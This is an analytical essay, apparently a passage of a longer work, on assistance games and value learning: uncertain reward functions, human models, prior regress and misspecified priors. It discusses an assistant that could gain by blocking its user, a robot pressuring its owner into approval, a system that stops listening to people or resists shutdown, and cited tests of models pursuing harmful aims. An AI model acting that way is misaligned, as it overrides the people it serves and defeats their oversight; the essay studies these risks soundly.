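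This version treats the owner's behaviour as given. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit Rohin Shah and colleagues with showing in 2020 that finding the robot's best policy against a fixed human policy always amounts to solving a POMDP of this kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved a more general result, in which the human chooses her policy too. Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. In each round the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule for what to do under each possible θ. Because the coordinator never sees θ, its problem is a POMDP with a single known reward function.

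Malik and colleagues give the coordinator's number of options as $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|$. In the office-supplies game, the human and the robot each have three actions, so with ten possible values of θ the coordinator would choose among 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 combinations in a round.

The coordinator doesn't need a hand-written human model, because the calculation produces the human's policy along with the robot's. But this assumes that both players will follow the plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. A designer building a robot for actual people has to write a model of their behaviour by hand.

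The 2016 paper ends by recommending that designers put no specific purpose into the machine, and instead build machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". But by the paper's theorem, the machine has a purpose from the start, to maximise $\tilde R$. The reduction therefore supports the premise about inputs, but it does not make the agent dangerous, just as a known definition of success does not make the key-finding robot dangerous.

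Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, built a working example. Their assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the blueprint. The reward parameter θ is the blueprint, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible ones. The prior is a collection of house designs, from which the training program picks one for each game. The human model combines planning with imitation of five people recorded in 18 building sessions. The reward is +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

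The researchers settled all of this before they trained the assistant. During a game, the assistant's estimate of the blueprint keeps changing. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high. When the player knocked out a block, it removed the other blocks that were too high.

The same project shows how a mistake one level up can do harm. An earlier version of the assistant learned poorly, partly because the shared reward depended on the player's actions as well as its own. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly. But the researchers warn that this version no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the player from acting so that it can do the work itself. This could happen even though the assistant would be just as unsure of the blueprint as before.

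### What "fixed" can mean

People who call an objective fixed may mean that somebody wrote it down at design time, that evidence about people cannot change it, or that it recommends the same thing whatever people do. An ordinary fixed objective has all of these properties. An uncertain agent has some of them:

| | Written down at design time? | Closed to evidence about people? | Constant in what it recommends? |
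|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertain agent: candidates and human model | Yes | Yes | No, since the recommendation also depends on the evidence |
| Uncertain agent: probabilities over the candidates | Only the starting values | No | No, while evidence keeps arriving |

Every program starts from something that somebody wrote, so objecting that the prior and the human model are written in advance is a weak criticism. It would count equally against every proposal.

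The uncertain agent's recommendations change with evidence. The robot throws out the box if the owner says yes to this and keeps it if she says no. Evidence can also correct a bad prior. Suppose the owner wants to keep the box, but the designer sets the robot's initial probability of this at 0.05. If signs that she wants it are independent and have a 10 per cent error rate, each one multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. One sign raises the probability to 0.32, two raise it to 0.81 and three to 0.97. A robot with a fixed objective that counted the box as rubbish would keep counting it as rubbish however many signs it saw.

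This has two limits. The robot with a doubt of 0.05 throws the box out without asking, so it can learn only from evidence that reaches it before it acts. Once no more evidence can arrive, the agent again pursues a single averaged objective.

The charge that the agent is closed to evidence is true of its human model. Suppose that over several years the owner approves throwing out a hundred boxes, then rescues fifty of them from the bin. A robot with a doubt of 0.3 for each box and an assumed error rate of 0.1 would have expected four or five rescues. But it cannot conclude that she approves things carelessly, because it treats the error rate as fixed. It attributes the fifty rescues to extraordinarily bad luck and takes her next yes as seriously as the first. A designer could give the robot probabilities over error rates too, though this raises the question of where those probabilities come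 from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the effect of a similar number, λ, in a simulated navigation task. λ sets how close to optimal the robot assumes the human's behaviour is. If λ is 0, the robot treats her route as unrelated to her preferences and learns nothing from it. If λ is very high, the robot assumes she will take the single best route. Many reward functions share the same best route, so she can't show the robot which one is hers. The robot served her best at values in between. The designer has to find that range, because the human's demonstrations never change λ.

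Evidence can correct a poor choice of starting probabilities as long as the true reward function is on the list, so the claim that nothing can correct the inputs is too strong. But evidence cannot add a missing reward function or repair a wrong human model.

### The exchange of October 2022

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, October 2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, includes a short exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It begins with Alexander's attempt to explain their disagreement. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long doubted the plans of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

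Alexander compares the uncertain agent to one whose owner has written down her goals, sealed them in an envelope and locked it in a safe deposit box. The agent has to maximise whatever the envelope contains. In an assistance game, the owner's brain takes the place of the envelope, and the agent infers her goals from what she does.

He then asks how the agent should do this, given that people do not have a tidy list of goals for it to find. He had spent the day rewriting his article while frowning and sometimes cursing at the keyboard, which could suggest that he enjoys rewriting articles and cursing. Heroin would probably stimulate his brain's reward centres more than anything else. People want a thing under one name and oppose it under another. On his worst days he has wished that the world did not exist. A program that infers preferences needs rules for all of these cases. Some rules would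 lead to outcomes he would call good, and others would be disastrous.

Making an AI uncertain about its objective moves the problem up a level. Instead of having to write down human preferences and get them right the first time, somebody has to write down the rules for determining those preferences and get the rules right the first time.

Russell replied that this misses the point. Suppose someone asks him to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number in his head. If he instead writes down a square-root algorithm and proves it correct, he has clearly made progress. By Alexander's reasoning, he said, all of computer science only moves the problem up a level.

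Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He agreed that learning preferences is progress over writing them in by hand, and that a rule able to learn all human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. By "simpler" he means lower in algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. But he denied that this gives anyone the rule, or that the rule must fit in twenty lines of code. He said that if somebody tries to state such a rule in English, either it will be too vague to mean anything or he will be able to show how it kills people. He offers no proof that this holds for every possible proposal.

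Yudkowsky had made the same point five years earlier in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* (2017). He reasons that all the complexity of human values must be somewhere in human brains, so a fairly short program might be able to extract it. He also considers a more modest problem, in which an AI has to identify a limited task, such as making one strawberry with molecular nanotechnology and then stopping, with few side effects. He sees no strong reason to think that the rule for this would be complex, but he objects that nobody has proposed one that works even in principle.

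One of his reasons is that a machine can interfere with the signals people send it. Suppose a designer tells a machine to pursue one goal if a future signal reads 1 and another if it reads 2. The machine gains by forcing the signal to the value that selects the easier goal.

Assistance games avoid this particular problem. θ is set before the game starts, so the owner's answer is evidence of what she wants and does not determine it. Suppose the household robot could pressure her into saying yes whatever she wanted. A human model that accounted for the pressure would assign "yes" a probability of 1 in both states, so the robot's doubt would stay at 0.3 and throwing out the box would be worth 4 to it. An honest answer is worth 6, so the robot has no reason to pressure her.

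The protection depends on the human model. If the owner says yes only because the robot has asked nine times, and the model treats this as an ordinary yes, the robot's doubt falls to 0.05 although it has learned nothing. Yudkowsky's other reason also still applies. People make mistakes, especially on complicated questions, and some plans go wrong in ways nobody notices until it is too late.

Neither man conceded the larger point. Russell added that the disasters in the institute's examples happen only if the prior rules out people's true preferences altogether, and Yudkowsky added that even a perfect learning rule would not make a machine accept being shut down.

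### What plays the part of the proof?

Russell's comparison depends on the words "prove that it is correct". To find the square root of 200, a programmer can start from a guess, say 10, divide 200 by it to get 20, and average the two to get 15. Repeating the step gives 14.17 and then 14.142, which is right to three decimal places. She can define the right answer without mentioning this method, as a number that gives 200 when multiplied by itself. She also has a proof that the method converges on that answer, and she can check any result by squaring it.

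*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues including Russell, studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly and share one reward function. The human sees a hidden fact about the world, while the assistant sees only her actions. The paper defines "assistance regret" as the gap between the reward the pair receives and the reward it would have received from the best joint policies chosen in hindsight. It presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this repeated game.

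This is a proof of correctness relative to the common reward function. In Russell's comparison, it guarantees that the program finds the root of whatever number it receives. It does not show that a person's wants form a reward function, or that her actions reveal that function in the way the model assumes.

A general result about Bayes' rule also shows that, in a simple case with finitely many candidate objectives, the probabilities converge on the true one with enough evidence if three conditions hold. The prior must give the true objective more than zero probability, the human model must be right, and people's behaviour must differ from one candidate to another. So an assistance agent has something like a proof of correctness, but the critics doubt its assumptions.

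Researchers who work on human models also doubt them. Skalse and Abate write in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the most common models in the current literature assume that people behave optimally, make random errors that become rarer as the stakes rise, or act as randomly as their goals allow. They write that the true relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of these. In his introduction to an interview with Shah, Filan (2020) said that a designer could specify exactly how humans fall short of optimal, "except that we don't know that either".

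Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, two of the researchers who introduced assistance games, have made a similar criticism. With Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, they warn that goal inference can fail when people do not behave as the human model assumes, or when the possible goals are hard to identify. In their example, a robot wrongly infers that a person wants to go through door B. They propose that the robot try to increase her empowerment, roughly the range of outcomes she could bring about, without guessing her goal. But a designer still has to decide what counts as a different outcome. In the example, opening door D adds nothing because it leads to the same place as door C, though it would matter to a person who cared which way she went.

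Designers also have no check comparable to squaring a proposed square root. The researchers in the Minecraft project can count the wrong blocks because they have the blueprint, but nobody has a blueprint of what a person wants. The usual test is therefore whether the model predicts what she does. Machine learning is good at predicting observed signals, as Steinhardt and Evans point out, but it is less helpful for judging whether a model has inferred the hidden variables correctly.

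A program that models the traveller as trying to save money will still predict her bus rides very well, even though she takes the bus to cut her carbon emissions. The two explanations predict different choices only when the cheaper option has higher emissions. The program could therefore pass every test until it books her a cheap flight with higher emissions.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how an assistance game might train a chatbot, which makes it easier to see what would need checking. The candidate goals would be a large collection of written descriptions of tasks people might want done. The human model would be a language model that plays a person with one of those tasks, perhaps after extra training on real conversations. A second language model would read the task description and judge whether the chatbot had completed the task. The researchers expect such a chatbot to ask more clarifying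 questions and to have less reason to deceive, because deceiving the simulated person would not change the judge's assessment.

One suggestion for a coding assistant is to use a set of tests that the finished program must pass. Tests are the closest thing here to checking a square root by squaring it, since anyone can run them. But somebody has to write the tests, and an assistant that learns to pass them has no reason to meet requirements they leave out. The judge's idea of a completed task has the same problem, because the designers choose it before training and the chatbot cannot question it.

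Russell is right that there is less to get wrong. The designers of the Minecraft assistant did not have to write a reward function for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, and they could test one learning rule on houses it had never seen. But his comparison with square roots fails at the last step he mentions, the proof. Programmers had a definition of the square root before they had an algorithm for it, whereas a large part of the problem with human preferences is defining the correct output.

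### Specifications that stop updating

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that the trouble starts at what he calls closure, the moment when a specification stops updating from the process it governs. He says specifying values cannot itself be the mistake, because every mind and every government works from specifications of some kind. He also doesn't think the fault lies in the level at which a designer writes the specification.

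Spizzirri gives three reasons why a closed specification of human values will go wrong. The first is David Hume's point that facts alone do not settle what ought to be done. A person may choose an option out of a deep ethical commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding, and the record of her choice looks the same in each case. The second is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, in which case no single reward function can represent them all. The third, Spizzirri's own, is that a capable machine changes the world its specification was written for. Suppose a machine must get a user's consent before it acts, and consent means explicit approval. If the user comes to trust the machine so much that she approves things she would once have refused, the machine still satisfies the rule, but the rule no longer protects what it was meant to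 protect.

Designers have partial remedies for each difficulty, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. For example, keeping several objectives is consistent with Berlin's point, but the machine must still choose a single action, and its activity may change what the objectives mean. He admits that his argument does not rule out a closed method that nobody has thought of yet.

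An assistance agent updates its probabilities over θ with each thing the human does, and Spizzirri calls this a genuine structural improvement on the usual way of training chatbots. There, developers learn a reward model from human ratings, freeze it and train the chatbot against it. Retraining on newer ratings, he says, only replaces the old snapshot with a fresher one. But he still counts the assistance agent as closed. He lists four things that can be frozen: a system's internal parameters, its objective, human oversight of it, and the concepts it uses to interpret values. He defines a system as closed if both its objective and its concepts are frozen. He thinks uncertainty about θ keeps human oversight from being frozen but leaves the objective frozen, because the agent still optimises against a fixed model of human preferences.

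Whether the objective is fixed depends on how one describes the agent. After the bus ride, the booking program's average scores changed enough for it to switch to the cheap flight. Human behaviour changed the objective if the objective is these averages, but not if it is the reward function of the POMDP, with θ as part of the state. The bookings are the same under both descriptions. Spizzirri says that one can determine, for any given system, whether its objective changes in response to its own operation, but for this agent the answer depends on which description one picks. The open system he wants would have the same problem, because a critic could describe whatever rule revised its values as a fixed specification.

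His point about concepts is harder to answer. Because the booking program updates only θ, it cannot add emissions to its list of things the traveller might care about, or conclude that she has no consistent reward function. As Spizzirri puts it, the agent is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but never about whether she has one.

How much this matters depends on the system. Spizzirri thinks a closed specification is often adequate for a tool with a narrow task and people watching it, which would cover most booking programs. He worries about autonomous systems that outgrow their specifications. As evidence that this already happens, he cites tests in which frontier AI models pursued harmful aims once they had tools and could act on their own. Those results may well support his criticism of current training methods, but they provide little evidence about agents that keep explicit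 probabilities over reward functions. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that the usual training does not encourage chatbots to stay uncertain about what a user wants.

Spizzirri proposes to build systems whose values, and the concepts behind them, develop through continued interaction with people. He has not yet built one, and he says the strongest objection to his paper is that "open specification" may be only a placeholder for a solution. People would also have to monitor such a system for signs that its values were going astray, and he leaves open whether they could do this without turning the monitoring rules into another closed specification.

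## Does the regress end if the agent also doubts its prior and its human model?

The household robot treated fifty rescued boxes as bad luck because its designer had programmed it to be certain that the owner's error rate was 10 per cent. The designer could instead give it several candidate error rates and priors, each with its own probability. A critic can then ask who chose those probabilities. If the designer adds probabilities over them, the critic can ask again, and so on without end. How much this regress matters depends on how each extra layer changes the robot's behaviour.

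### Two priors that act like one

Suppose the designer has two kinds of customer in mind. A tidy owner wants to keep one in ten boxes of papers, and a hoarder wants to keep half. The designer doesn't know which kind will buy the robot, so she gives each a probability of 0.5. As before, throwing out a box is worth 10 or −10, and the owner answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time.

| | Tidy owner (doubt 0.1) | Hoarder (doubt 0.5) | Equal mixture of the two | Single doubt of 0.3 |
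|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts at once | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Robot asks and waits | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The mixture and the single doubt give the same values because 10(1 − 2p) and 10(1 − p − ε) are both linear in the doubt p, so averaging the values is the same as averaging the doubts first. The owner's answer also shifts the robot's doubt about this box by the same amount in both cases. So for a single box the second layer changes nothing, even though the robot can ask.

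The statistician Leonard Savage discusses this difficulty in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972). He observes that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and that it is tempting to express this with probabilities about probabilities. He credits Max Woodbury with the objection that these average out into a single "composite" probability, which is then used just as the simple probability was.

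Savage also thought that anyone who added a second layer could hardly avoid an endless hierarchy. He expected the same objection to apply to the whole hierarchy, since its composite probability would be the limit of the successive averages. Suppose the robot's designer is 80 per cent sure of her even split between owners and gives the other 20 per cent to a split of nine tidy owners to one hoarder. The even split has an average doubt of 0.3 and the other has 0.14, so the three layers together give 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.268. For the first box, she could have used 0.268 instead of the three layers.

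A footnote in Savage's book mentions another way to represent unsure opinions, using a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The robot might keep both doubts, 0.1 and 0.5, without weighting them, and choose the option whose worst value is highest. The worst value is 0 for acting and 4 for asking, so it asks. This avoids the averaging, but the designer has now built in the rule about worst values. Neth pointed out that agents without precise probabilities may also refuse free information.

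### What a second layer adds over many boxes

Savage's example of a trick penny shows when the layers of uncertainty start to matter. Someone may be sure that the probability of heads on the first toss is one half, yet be convinced that the penny always lands the same way. He would bet on the first toss just as someone who thinks the coin is fair would. After seeing one toss, he is certain of the next, while the other person still says one half.

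A household with many boxes works the same way. If the owner says no to the first box, the robot with two candidate priors raises its probability that she is a hoarder from 0.5 to about 0.74, and its doubt about the second box rises from 0.3 to 0.39. If she says yes, its doubt about the second box falls to 0.25. After five refusals, its doubt about the next box is almost 0.5. The robot with a single doubt of 0.3 learns only about the boxes she discusses.

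Statisticians call the two-layer arrangement a hierarchical model. *Bayesian Statistics* (2009), following I. J. Good, defines it as a model in which the prior for θ depends on a further unknown quantity φ. Here φ represents whether the owner is tidy or a hoarder.

The designer can treat the human model in the same way. Suppose she gives a probability of 7/8 to an owner who errs 5 per cent of the time and 1/8 to one who errs 45 per cent of the time. The average is 10 per cent, so on the first box the robot behaves exactly as it did before. Now suppose that the owner approves throwing out two boxes and then rescues both from the bin, and that a rescue always reveals what she really wanted. What the robot does with the third box depends on which inputs the designer left open:

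| What the robot can revise | Doubt about the third box | Expected error rate | Value of acting | Value of asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 6.0 | ask |
| Prior only | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 4.2 | ask |
| Error rate only | 0.30 | 0.42 | 4.0 | 2.8 | act |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 1.0 | ask |

The robot that can revise only its estimate of the owner's error rate concludes that she is careless and stops asking her. It doesn't consider that she may want to keep more boxes than it thought, because its designer left out that possibility. This is a small example of how hard it is to tell preferences from biases. An extra layer of uncertainty can therefore make a robot better or worse, depending on which other inputs it can't revise.

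All four robots still have the same basic structure. Write m for the unknown error rate, θᵢ for what the owner wants done with box i, and yᵢ for her answer. For n boxes, the robot that can revise both inputs starts from

$$P(\phi,m,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n,y_1,\dots,y_n)=P(\phi)\,P(m)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\theta_i\mid\phi)\,P(y_i\mid\theta_i,m)$$

An agent that also doubts its prior and its human model has one probability distribution over a longer list of unknowns. Adding a layer above φ adds a factor to the product. Evidence still cannot add an unknown to the list or change how the factors fit together. The reduction to a POMDP also works, with φ and m joining θ in the hidden state. So the critics are right that the designer writes every layer in advance, though with more layers, evidence can correct more of her mistakes.

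### Including every hypothesis

To avoid leaving a hypothesis off the list, the designer could try to include every one. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior, now called a universal prior, that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, so a program 10 bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Bayes' rule then updates these weights as evidence comes in.

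Savage shows that if a person starts out assigning probability zero to an unknown quantity lying in some range, no amount of evidence will change his mind, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability and zero times anything is zero. A universal prior removes this serious danger for computable hypotheses by giving each of them a probability above zero.

But several things remain fixed. Somebody chooses the programming language in which to measure length, although in the long run this makes little difference to predictions. The agent also cannot give up Bayes' rule. In a discussion of *Normativity*, his 2020 essay on how machines might learn what they ought to do, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski grants that Solomonoff's method makes few assumptions compared with ordinary machine learning, but adds that it has no way to update against using Bayes' rule to decide which program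 is best.

A more practical weakness for learning preferences is that the method's guarantees only concern predictions. Demski observes in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that they cover information about sense data but not other kinds of question, such as whether a hypothesis is a good one. Suppose two programs always make the same correct predictions about what the owner of the boxes does. In one, she wants to keep her papers and approves things carelessly. In the other, she enjoys fishing boxes out of the bin. Nothing she does will change the ratio between the programs' weights, so the shorter one keeps its advantage. If that is the second program, the robot may throw out more boxes to help her.

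Favouring short programs is harmless when any accurate predictor will do, but it matters a great deal when the robot acts on the reward function inside the predictor. Demski regards shortness as a useful rule of thumb and wants to judge hypotheses by other standards as well. The full method also requires unlimited computation, so a real machine must leave out most programs. If the true one is among them, the machine may settle on the nearest wrong hypothesis.

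### Taking the limit

Another reply is that the starting point eventually stops mattering. This could mean that the evidence overwhelms the prior, or that the answer stops changing once the agent has considered enough levels of doubt.

The claim about evidence is the convergence result for Bayes' rule, and Savage gives a version of it for a coin with an unknown bias. Suppose one designer's robot starts with a probability of 0.05 that the owner wants to keep a box, and another's starts with 0.5. Three independent signs that the owner wants to keep it, strong enough to raise the lower probability to 0.97, would raise the higher one to 0.999. But this agreement depends on both designers using the same human model. If the three signs all came from one misunderstanding, both robots would become confident for the same bad reason.

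The claim about levels has a longer history in economics and philosophy. Economists met the regress when they tried to model people who cannot work out their best choice. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, describes someone who can take either $100 or a second prize, which is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. He knows the rule but not what it implies. He could take the $100, try a calculator, or buy a book of algorithms, and he may not know which of these is best. An economist who assumes that he picks the best way of deciding has to explain how someone who can't find the best prize can find the best method for choosing one, and adding a method for choosing methods raises the same question.

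Lipman proves that the process reaches a resting point, a set of options that already includes every way the person could refine his view of those same options. The sequence may have to continue beyond all the finite levels (first, second, third and so on) to reach it, into what mathematicians call the transfinite.

Lipman stresses that the economist, not the person, works through this regress, in order to describe the person's situation completely. At the end of it, the person chooses what looks best to him, and Lipman allows that his perceptions may be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". The result therefore rebuts the objection that a model of limited reasoning is incoherent, but a robot could fit his model and still have quite mistaken beliefs about its owner.

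Philosophers face the same regress over what people ought to do. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) asks how to act when one is unsure which moral view is right. Someone torn between maximising expected value and a more cautious rule seems to need a further rule for choosing between them, and she may be unsure about that one too. Andrew Sepielli hoped to show that each step up would eliminate at least one of her options, so that she would eventually reach a decision.

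A fixed-point theorem from this literature gives conditions under which the verdicts do settle on a single number for each action:

- All the theories she takes seriously score actions on one common scale.
- There are finitely many of these theories. Each gives a verdict in every case, and small changes in its inputs produce only small changes in its verdict.
- The same theories, with the same probabilities, apply at every level.
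- When the theories disagree about an action's worth, its true worth for her lies strictly between the lowest verdict and the highest.

Suppose an action is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent splits her confidence equally between two rules. Averaging values the action at 5. A cautious rule takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case, which gives 2.5. She then applies both rules to her uncertainty between 5 and 2.5, and gets 3.75 from averaging and 3.125 from the cautious rule. The next round gives about 3.44 and 3.28, and further rounds converge to 3⅓. A second version of the theorem doesn't require continuity or the same theories at every level, but the levels must continue into the transfinite.

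The result depends heavily on the conditions. Suppose she gives 99 per cent of her confidence to averaging and 1 per cent to a rule that scores each action by its worst case. An action has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 0. The worst-case rule gives 0 at every level, while averaging gives 9.9, then 9.801, losing 1 per cent each time. After 917 levels the action scores below a guaranteed gain of 0.001, and in the limit it is worth nothing. The worst-case rule violates the last condition. If she also gives some confidence to a rule that scores each action by its best case, the verdicts never converge. In a case from MacAskill, two actions swap scores at every level, so neither ever wins, but this depends on rescaling the scores after each step, which the common scale rules out.

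Convergence yields a definite answer only after someone excludes the rules that would prevent one, and that answer can still be absurd. A designer who relied on the limit would have to justify those exclusions on other grounds.

### Feedback at every level

Demski shares the critics' worry that uncertainty about values may leave "the same problem one level up". He wants a machine that people can correct at every level, rather than one that relies on designers getting a particular level right. The household robot's owner might tell it that she wants this box, that her answers before breakfast mean little, or that it is too quick to conclude that she is careless. The last remark is about how the robot interprets evidence, and none of the robots in the table could use that correction.

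People can comment usefully on only a few levels, so lessons have to carry over from one level to another. Appointing a separate overseer for the robot's reasoning doesn't help, because then nobody can correct the overseer. Demski wants a level that also oversees itself, so that there is no higher level where new mistakes can enter. He compares this to the infinite collection of counting numbers, which does not get any larger when one more item is added.

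A commenter objected that any such system still runs on formal rules, so there must be something it cannot change its mind about. Demski replied by comparing a programmable computer with a lump of matter. The computer's hardware is rigid, but it places few limits on what the programs can do. He hopes for something between such a computer and Solomonoff's method, with fixed machinery that could still learn any particular way of choosing hypotheses. That is a reasonable answer to the objection, although he has no finished system. In his account, the machine's trust in a hypothesis may depend on its trust in that same hypothesis, and he says it is quite unclear how to update such beliefs.

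Demski's most detailed attempt, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, suggests that the greater danger lies in the information people supply at the start. It builds on the quantilizer, a procedure that takes a set of options people consider safe, ranks them by a score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. If a random member of the set leads to catastrophe with probability c, the risk from this procedure is at most c/q. With c at one in a million and q at 1 per cent, the limit is one in 10,000.

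In Demski's design, people provide the first safe set and scoring rule. Each round then selects systems that supply the safe set and scoring rule for the next, until another round changes nothing. If the risk limit grew a hundredfold each round, it would be one in 100 after the second round and would guarantee nothing after the third. Demski thinks this might be avoided if each round gets much better at detecting catastrophes, but he has no argument that it would.

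The outcome then depends on where the process begins. He expects nonsense with very little human input and a high risk of capable systems with bad aims with a moderate amount. With enough input, he thinks the process might reach good results from many different starting points, which he calls a basin of attraction, but he expects other, equally consistent sets of values to have basins of similar size. He also warns that a half-trained system could stop listening to people on matters where it is sure they are mistaken. By the end of the essay he doubts that quantilizers are the right place to start.

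### Where an agent has to start

Any agent that can question its own aims faces some form of this regress. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, notes that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. Tarsney (2024), in *Metanormative regress*, argues that because of the regress, philosophers must accept at least one norm that applies to everyone whatever they believe, though it need not be about which actions are right. People revise their values without having settled these questions.

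So the regress is not vicious, because the robot can act without completing an infinite calculation, and its designer does not have to justify every layer by the one above. Demski accepts that nobody can avoid all assumptions.

The designer's top-level prior can still do harm, and a prior that rules out the truth is much more dangerous than one that gives it too little probability. Suppose three designers build robots for a hoarder. One gives tidy owners and hoarders equal probability, and another thinks nine owners in ten are tidy. Their robots start with doubts of 0.3 and 0.14 about whether the owner wants a given box thrown out. After the hoarder has refused to part with ten boxes, both robots have a doubt of 0.50 about the next one, so the designers' disagreement has no lasting effect. The third designer has never met a hoarder and includes only tidy owners. Her robot has a doubt of 0.1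 about the eleventh box and will have the same doubt about the hundredth, because its prior doesn't allow it to learn that the owner is a hoarder.

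## What happens when the true preferences lie outside the prior?

The robot whose designer left hoarders out of the prior kept a doubt of 0.1 about every box, so it was always too ready to throw things out but never certain that it should. A robot can also have no doubt about what it is going to do.

### A doubt of zero

Suppose that every candidate reward function on the household robot's list treats old papers as clutter. The candidates may disagree about how much noise the owner will tolerate or how bare she likes the hall, but all of them score throwing out the box at +10, so the robot has no doubt about the box. Under every candidate, asking can only lead the owner to stop a good action by mistake. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, acting is worth 10 to the robot and asking is worth 9, so it throws out the box without asking.

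In fact the box holds her father's letters, and losing them is worth −10 to her. If the robot had asked, she would have approved by mistake one time in ten, for an expected loss of 1. The robot calculates that asking would lose 1 point, but it would have saved 9.

Telling the robot about the letters doesn't help. If she says no a hundred times, the robot calculates that the probability of a hundred independent mistakes in a row is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But its prior gives her true preferences a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule cannot raise, so the robot still puts her answers down to mistakes.

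The statistician Dennis Lindley advised leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million, even for the moon being made of green cheese. If the robot starts with the same one-in-a-million probability that the owner wants the box, each independent "no" multiplies the odds by 9, and seven raise the probability to 0.83. Like any confident robot, it will still act before asking if it gets the chance, but people can change its belief beforehand.

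Designers usually enter a zero by omission, as when nobody thinks of sentimental value while drawing up the list.

### Where the probability goes instead

If the prior leaves out the true reward function, the probabilities of the others must still add up to 1. Suppose a designer assumes that owners want to keep either 10 or 30 per cent of their boxes, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The robot goes to a hoarder who wants to keep half. With a 10 per cent error rate in her answers, she says no to half the boxes.

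| | Wants to keep 10% | Wants to keep 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of "no" answers | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Divergence from her true share, 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.054 |
| Probability after 20 answers, 10 of them "no" | 0.015 | 0.985 |
| Probability after 40 answers, 20 of them "no" | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

The divergence in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly a candidate predicts the data:

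$$D(q\,\|\,q_\theta)=\sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{q_\theta(y)}$$

Here q(y) is the true probability of the answer y, and q_θ(y) is the probability that candidate θ gives it. The odds between two candidates grow exponentially with the number of answers, at a rate equal to the difference between their divergences. The robot therefore becomes almost certain that the owner wants to keep 30 per cent of her boxes, though neither candidate is true. Its near-certainty reflects how much better this candidate predicts than the other, and the candidate can still predict badly.

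The error does little harm here because the robot still asks, even though its doubt about the next box is 0.3 instead of 0.5. But nothing in the calculation ensures that the best predictor is safe to act on.

The general result goes back to Berk (1966), who proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of candidates that depends on the model, the prior and the true source of the data. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the analysis to very large families of candidates and showed that the posterior concentrates near those with the smallest divergence from the truth.

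Both results need conditions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that the posterior may not concentrate near the nearest candidate even if the prior gives that neighbourhood some probability. Berk's set can also contain several candidates, and then the posterior need not settle, so the robot can become nearly certain of one false candidate and later of another. Suppose the designer had listed owners who keep 30 per cent and owners who keep 70 per cent, both equally far from the hoarder. If 55 of her first 100 answers are "no", the odds are about 760 to 1 that she keeps 70 per cent. If only 45 of the next 100 are "no", the odds return to even, and another 100 answers like those make it 760 to 1 that she keeps 30 per cent.

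The same thing happens outside theory. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* tests a method for inferring which wiring rule produced a map of connections between neurons. One test used a map generated from a known rule but left that rule off the list of candidates. The posterior concentrated on one or two rules that resembled the missing one, instead of spreading evenly over the list. The paper describes this as having some value, because the rules that ended with no probability were almost all very unlike the true one. A long and varied list can therefore still bring an agent close to the truth.

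These results also assume that the observer's actions do not affect what it sees, as *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) makes explicit. Economists use the Berk–Nash equilibrium for an agent whose actions do shape its evidence. In this equilibrium, the agent's belief is the best available fit to the data its actions produce, and those actions are the best ones given the belief. A robot that never asks about papers is in this position, since it seldom hears evidence against its view of them.

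### A sign error and a shutdown button

A designer might leave out the truth by a slip of programming and not for want of imagination. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines such a case. (CIRL abbreviates the original name of the assistance game.) His robot must choose between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth

$$2-52\,\theta$$

The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. Depending on θ, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human tells the robot which action to take, and the robot updates its belief about θ from her order, assuming she errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

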